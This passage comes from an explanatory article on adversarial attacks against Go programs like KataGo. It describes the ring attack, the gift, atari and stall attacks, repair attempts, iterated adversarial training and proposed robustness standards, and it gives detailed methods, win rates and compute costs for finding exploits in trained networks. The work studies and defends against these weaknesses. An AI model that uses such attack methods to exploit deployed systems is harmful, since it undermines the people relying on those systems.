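Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only to neighbouring points, so Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing partial counts from stone to stone in each direction. Suppose a stone in a row has one liberty of its own and receives counts of 3 from the east and 1 from the west. It adds its own liberty to each count, passing 4 to the west and 2 to the east. Adding its own liberty to both incoming counts gives the group's total, 5.

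This works as long as the group does not form a ring, because each liberty's count can reach a stone by only one route. Suppose a ring of 16 stones, the outline of a five-by-five square, has four liberties. A count that travels clockwise collects all four in one lap and can then go round again, reaching 8 after two laps and 12 after three. KataGo's 2022 network has 40 blocks of two convolutional layers each, enough for five laps at one stone per layer. If the network counts this way, it will treat the ring as far too safe to lose a capturing race, so KataGo will play elsewhere.

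KataGo's inputs do include liberties, but they only mark groups with one, two or three. The network has to estimate larger numbers itself.

To count correctly on a ring, the network would need to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu compares failing to do this to a common programming mistake, in which a program follows connections without marking the places it has visited. Such a program may work on a branching structure but fail on a loop. Counting without keeping track needs less memory, so a network is likely to learn that method first.

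Training then does little to replace this method, because it fails only on large rings, which are rare. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them. Wu estimates that large rings not already safe for another reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

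Wu was more than 70% confident that this combination of convolutional networks and rare examples was the main cause of the error, even if some details were wrong. He acknowledged having no direct evidence that the network uses this algorithm.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects that KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his theory, because those groups do not form large rings. Another reader suggested that KataGo might mistake the small living group inside the ring for a dead one. Wu's edited positions count against this, because the error disappeared while the inner group was still surrounded.

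A local rule for recognising eyes could also fail on rings. An eye is false if the stones around it are not securely connected, because the opponent can threaten some of them and force their owner to fill the eye. On a ring, these stones may be connected around the far side, which can make the eye real. When Wu prepared ring positions for KataGo's training in December 2022, he varied the number of such eyes as well as the number of liberties. But miscounted liberties explain KataGo's losses better, because the attack depends on rings looking safer than they are, and mistaking a real eye for a false one would have the opposite effect.

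### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared what happens inside KataGo's network when it evaluates two nearly identical positions, one with a ring and one without. In one pair, based on one of Pelrine's games, changing the colour of a single stone opens the ring. This changes the score by at most one point and does not affect the best moves, the number of liberties or which groups are alive, but KataGo's evaluation changes dramatically.

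For each position, the researchers recorded the activations (the numbers the network's units produce) at about 40 layers. Each layer has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board. No earlier layer showed a comparable difference.

The same channels stood out in a position built by hand and, less strongly, in one where the ring was safe. They did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was already open and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone, so the channels probably do not react to just any small change in a position.

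Wang and colleagues also compared the 2022 network with later ones that had trained on ring positions. Given the same ring, the 2022 network and the newest one differed strongly in the same layer 26 channels that changed when the ring was opened.

The study does not confirm that the network counts liberties in the way Wu described. The newest network's activations began to diverge before layer 26, with pronounced differences around layers 21 and 22, so Wang and colleagues think the error may start earlier. A difference across the whole board also does not look like a count for one group. It could reflect a change in the network's estimate of who is winning, which any serious misjudgement of a large group would cause. Altering these channels directly and checking whether KataGo then judges the ring correctly would be a stronger test, but the researchers only observed them.

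### A program without convolutional layers

If the error comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a different kind of network might avoid it. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues then replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into two-by-two-point patches and can relate any patch to any other in a single layer.

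They trained the 16-layer network from scratch for 563 GPU-days, only on games it played against itself. They estimate it was about as strong as the best professionals at 32,768 visits per move. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7 dan, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4 dan. Li won the first with the Flying Dagger, the complicated opening that other programs had also misplayed, and agreed to avoid it in the second.

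The transformer still misjudged rings.

| Adversary | Transformer's visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained only against KataGo | 512 | 2.5% |
| Adapted by further training against the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Adapting the adversary took about 410 GPU-days, less than training the transformer. In one game, the transformer captured the group inside its ring at move 255, as a person normally would to save the ring. The adversary then played into the emptied space again, built another inner group and captured the ring at move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits.

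*Vision transformer* concludes that convolutional networks are not the root cause of the error. Its experiment shows that replacing the convolutional layers is not enough to remove the error, but Wu could still be right about how KataGo's network makes it. A transformer could still learn a rule that fails on rings if that rule is simpler and almost always works. The two networks may also fail for different reasons, since the study did not examine how the transformer judges groups.

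Testing the transformer also gave weaker evidence than testing a fully trained program would have, because its training used less than 4% as much computation as that of KataGo's 2022 network. Tseng and colleagues say that a much deeper transformer or another design might solve the problem. One network they cite, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but still made errors.

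### Rings that self-play does not test

After the transformer experiment, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely cause. A program that trains against itself always faces an opponent that makes the same misjudgments. Suppose Black has a ring that White could capture, but the network overestimates its safety. White then has little reason to attack the ring and Black has little reason to defend it, so it usually survives, and the result seems to confirm the network's estimate.

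This would explain why millions of games did not correct the error. It also fits the results for the transformer, which learned by self-play too. KataGo's later training supports this explanation as well, because self-play taught the network something about rings once some games began with them on the board. Its developers started a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from ring positions, and within two months the network's predictions for many of these positions changed substantially.

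But a lack of examples does not fully explain the mistake. Rings are rare in human games too, yet amateurs who understand liberties can usually see when one is in danger, because they apply the same rule to a ring as to any other group. Wu's theory explains how KataGo might have learned a faulty rule, which it could then keep because rings are rare.

The role of self-play is also hard to isolate. Tseng and colleagues proposed self-play as the common cause mainly because convolutional layers no longer seemed to be, and they acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues trained an equally strong program by another method, such as learning from human games or playing against a varied group of opponents. Such a comparison could show whether the error depends on self-play.

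A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion as Wu suggested how the two causes could work together. A network that cannot recognise rings in general might lose to rings in the top left corner and learn to play cautiously there. If the adversary then made rings in the top right, the network might learn to play cautiously there but forget what it learned about the top left. More training would then move the weakness around the board without removing it.

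### Whether the programs are superhuman

It may seem wrong to call a program superhuman if a strong amateur can beat it while giving it nine stones, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes this view. Its author had assumed that any adversary able to beat KataGo must be extremely strong, and was surprised that beginners could beat the adversary and that a person could copy its method.

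One critic replied that the title was misleading because people had not found the attack by themselves. It came from a training process similar to KataGo's, with up to 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The critic compared this with querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him. The critic considered it debatable whether someone who then used that method would really have beaten Carlsen.

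The post's author answered that chess players also prepare with computers. A player who finds a winning line with a computer's help and uses it against Carlsen still gets the win. Knowing something the opponent does not is a normal way to win.

This is a good reason to count Pelrine's wins as real wins, but Carlsen could study the loss and avoid the same line next time, whereas a fixed version of KataGo makes the same kind of mistake in game after game. That makes the program easier to exploit than a human champion, but it also means that its losses to the attack are a poor guide to its strength against someone who does not know the attack.

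Wang and colleagues use "superhuman" for a program that would beat the best people in ordinary play. The published title of their paper includes the word, but one citation on the website of FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the project, has "Professional-Level" instead. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR AI, told Scientific American in July 2024, for the article *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, that the researchers had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

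The qualified terms fit the evidence better than calling the programs "superhuman" without qualification or denying that they are superhuman at all. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, needed a two-stone handicap to win his 2026 match against KataGo and thought he could not win an even game. Against opponents who try to play good Go, the best programs are still stronger than any person.

Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called human robustness. A program fails it if an ordinarily skilled person, taking over some of the program's moves, could consistently and deliberately turn a loss into a win. An observer who knows everything about the game chooses when the person takes over, but the person does not know what will happen later. The word "deliberately" excludes beginners who happen to save a ring because they make unnecessary defensive moves everywhere.

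None of the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested meets this standard. In the cyclic attacks they illustrate, an amateur could save the ring by capturing the group inside it in time. That inner group has few liberties and cannot be defended.

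## Attempts to make Go programs resist attack

A program fails the human robustness standard if a person of ordinary skill could have avoided its losing mistakes. Tseng and colleagues added two other standards because this one does not measure how hard it is to find an attack that causes those mistakes, or whether more thinking time would help. They used all three to judge KataGo's own fix and a defence they built themselves.

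### Two further measures of robustness

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a chosen rate while using no more computation per move than the program does. Nobody can try every training method, so an experiment gives only an upper limit. If an adversary that took 2,000 GPU-days to train wins half its games, the true figure is 2,000 or less. For a 50% win rate, the figure is never higher than the computation used to train the program, because a second program trained the same way would win half the games. Tseng and colleagues therefore report an adversary's training computation as a share of its victim's. The measure makes sense only for attackers who cannot obtain the program's weights, since anyone who has them can win half the games with a copy.

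Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had each program play a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. A program is not robust in this sense if it needs much more extra search to overcome the adversary than to overcome the copy. All the defended programs failed this test against their strongest adversaries.

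### KataGo's repair

From December 2022, David Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions he had written by hand, based on the original cyclic attack. KataGo played both sides, so its network could learn from the results which rings survived. When players online found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, Wu added those too.

This worked against the original adversary. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the attack project's website, the KataGo network of May 2023, playing without search, beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The extra training took about 1,150 GPU-days, roughly half as many as the original attack.

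By December 2023, KataGo had been training on ring positions for a year, more than twice as long as it had by May. Tseng and colleagues attacked the December network in two ways, and later attacked the May 2024 network. The table includes the earlier attacks for comparison.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Won by the adversary | Adversary's share of KataGo's training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
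| June 2022 (before the repair) | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The percentages include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the training started from. The figure for the original attack is 10% rather than the 14% that Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo took more compute to train.

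### The gift attack

The gift attack, which does not use rings, gets KataGo to give away two stones, and superko then prevents it from capturing in return. In one example, KataGo plays White, and three points lie in a row with a white stone on the middle point and the other two empty. Black stones border the left and middle points, and white stones border the right one.

1. KataGo plays on the left point. Its two stones now have one liberty, the right point.
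2. The adversary plays there and captures both.
3. The capturing stone has one liberty, the middle point. If KataGo captured it by playing there, the board would look exactly as it did before step 1, so superko forbids the move.

Go players call this "sending two, returning one". The adversary arranges the surrounding stones so that it can use the delay to revive one of its dead groups. A person would play on the right point in step 1 and connect the stones.

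Tseng and colleagues found KataGo's mistake strange because KataGo had trained under superko, its inputs mark the moves that superko forbids, and the gift would have gained it nothing even if it could have recaptured. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge such positions, so the repair probably did not cause the error. But this adversary was highly specialised and won no games against the 2022 network, even when it used only 4 visits.

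The attack stops working when KataGo searches more, and the attacker's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten several programs with rings, could carry out the attack by hand against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack requires KataGo to search the area enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to find the consequences, which always follow within a few moves. Attacking with a ring is easier because the attacker can delay the capture for longer.

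### Larger rings

The new ring adversary of December 2023 built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, while the original adversary's shapes had varied. Tseng and colleagues suspected that the repair had blocked most other versions of the attack. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

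Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network against the May 2024 one. After 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo, the adversary had learned a version of the attack with a bigger, elongated ring. It was still improving when they stopped training because games against a victim with more search took a lot of compute.

The larger ring also worked against the December 2023 network. It won 35% of games against KataGo with 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained specifically against that network. Pelrine copied it on the third attempt against KataGo with 4,096 visits, but had needed more than twenty attempts to copy the narrower attack against KataGo with 512 visits. The repair had therefore left open an easier attack that the first adversary had not found.

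### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could devote only a little of KataGo's training to rings, because most users want a program that plays and analyses ordinary games well. Tseng and colleagues tested a more intensive defence, iterated adversarial training, which alternates between improving the victim and the adversary. They started with KataGo's 2022 network and the original adversary and repeated both steps nine times.

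1. **Defence.** The victim plays 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, which stays fixed. It plays the rest against itself to preserve its general strength.
2. **Attack.** The adversary trains against the improved victim, which now stays fixed, while the victim's search gradually increases.

| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Most visits the victim used during the attack's training |
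|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Defence took one eighteenth as much computation in total as attack. Each victim quickly learned to win over 95% of its games against the latest adversary when playing with 256 visits. The victims also kept beating the older adversaries, probably because games from every earlier round remained in the training data. But the victims rarely won every game, even though these adversaries played terrible Go.

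The attacks took more computation in later rounds. In round 1, the adversary reached a victim with 1,024 visits after 238 GPU-days, while in round 9 it took more than four times as long to reach 512. Part of this increase came from changes to the experiment. From round 4, the victim chose its moves in a way that made it stronger during training, and from round 9 the adversary had to win 90% of games instead of 75% before moving on from 256 visits. Tseng and colleagues also cut rounds 6 and 8 short to save computation.

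Every adversary attacked a ring, but the details changed. In round 2 the group inside the ring was very large, in rounds 4 to 6 it was small, and in rounds 7 and 8 it contained kos. The last adversary used a small diamond of stones. A person who could defend against one of these attacks could almost certainly defend against all of them, but the victims had to learn each version separately.

The ninth adversary, which the ninth victim had not trained against, won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. Training the adversary took 26% as much computation as training the victim, counting all the earlier rounds. The adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played during training.

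### Attacking the final program from outside

The ninth adversary's predecessors had practised against all the earlier victims, an advantage that an ordinary attacker would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two other adversaries only against the final victim.

| Adversary | Won at 512 visits | Won at 4,096 visits | Share of the victim's training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 81% | 4% | 5% |
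| Stall | 91% | 5% | 9% |

The atari adversary was trained from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. A group is in atari when it has only one liberty left, and this adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari. It gets the victim to build a ring that includes bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. A bamboo joint is normally secure, because if the opponent plays on one point in the gap, the owner can connect by playing on the other. When the ring is almost out of liberties, the adversary plays in one of these gaps. The victim connects as usual, but this fills its own last liberty and it loses the whole ring. It could have saved the ring by capturing any of several adversary stones in atari.

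The stall adversary passes on its first few moves before attacking a ring. In one game it did not place a stone until move 9. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, suggests that the passes may lead to positions unlike those in the victim's training, but does not confirm this. If the adversary passes as Black, White could win immediately on komi by passing too, but a setting prevented the victim from doing so.

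In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the work, Wu pointed out that the atari attack is still an attack on a ring. He doubted that the particular variant an adversary happens to find means much.

The nine rounds did not make an attack harder to find at low search. The atari adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network. The defence did help at high search. The original adversary had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, and both new adversaries stalled well short of that.

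But a longer run might have succeeded. The original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before its results against stronger search suddenly improved. The final victim could still lose to a ring attack at 65,536 visits, since the ninth adversary had a 42% win rate at that level.

The defence also made the final victim somewhat weaker, though it was still far stronger than any person. When both networks used 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it had started from, a difference of about 107 Elo points.

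Attacks on KataGo itself now require more compute, but the amount has hardly changed relative to the compute used to train KataGo. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train. The one that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671, including its earlier training, and had a lower win rate. KataGo's own training compute nearly doubled in the same period.

### KataGo's networks since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a test of how KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 handle rings. KataGo released a larger type of network in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because they would have had to adapt their software. KataGo's training site lists the strong networks that outside contributors supplied in March and April 2026, but it gives no results on ring positions. Its rating games are between networks that do not try to attack rings. AI Sensei's announcement about KataGo's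 transformers does not mention rings either.

Wu describes the problem as unsolved in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, but Wu expects it to keep failing in some rare ones. A capturing race can involve different numbers of liberties, shared liberties, eyes of different sizes, kos and more than two groups. Any of these can occur with a ring, so hand-written examples cannot cover every combination.

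The March 2026 network trained mostly on KataGo's existing games, including games that began from ring positions, so it probably resists the published attacks fairly well. It is probably less resistant to new adversaries, since every earlier KataGo network that researchers attacked with new adversaries eventually lost to one.

Greater strength alone does not show that a program resists attack. Tseng and colleagues' transformer became vulnerable to rings early in training, and it became no less vulnerable as it improved. However, it never trained on KataGo's special positions, so its results may not apply to KataGo's own transformers.

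### Remedies nobody has tested on a strong Go program

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. Wu's point about the number of combinations makes this doubtful. Training against nine versions of the attack was clearly not enough, though nine rounds are too few to show that there will always be new versions. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find them. One proposal, latent adversarial training, would disturb the numbers inside the network directly instead of searching for real games that mislead it. This could take much less computation, but the disturbances might not correspond to anything that can happen on a board.

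Another approach is to train against a population of different opponents. One such method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps every strategy it has learned, works out the mixture of them that is hardest to exploit, and trains a new strategy to beat that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, it might start with rock and add paper. The best mixture of those two plays paper every time, so it adds scissors. With all three, the best mixture plays each a third of the time, and no new strategy can beat it on average.

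In Go, PSRO might discover ring attacks by itself and train the program to resist them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested PSRO and a similar method, league training, in a simpler setting, the fighting game Street Fighter. Both methods generally made programs harder to exploit than training against a fixed opponent did, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every program more than half the time. In Go, training each new strategy might also take as much computation as the attacks above.

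Other methods aim directly for an equilibrium, a strategy against which no opponent can gain anything. They have worked in poker and in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree about 10^175 times as large as Go's. The training method for DeepNash, the Stratego program, penalizes each new version for differing too much from a reference strategy, which is updated periodically. This keeps the training from going in cycles.

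*GARIP* (2026) compared ordinary self-play with DeepNash's method and a new variant in Connect Four, Othello, Hex and a small form of shogi. In Connect Four, a freshly trained opponent won 79% of games against the ordinary program. But in one of the other games, ordinary self-play became steadily harder to exploit and beat both alternatives, winning 67% of games against DeepNash's method and 59% against the variant. The benefit of the alternatives therefore depends on the game. None of these programs used search, which KataGo relies on.

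A program could also keep learning while people attack it. The adversaries in these experiments all attacked a fixed victim, so they could repeat the same trick thousands of times. In the nine rounds, a victim needed at most 85 GPU-days to learn to resist an attack that had taken hundreds of GPU-days to develop, so a program that trained on its own defeats could probably keep up with an attacker who had to practise against it. But it would still lose the first games, and an attacker with a private copy of the program could prepare a new attack without giving the original anything to learn from.
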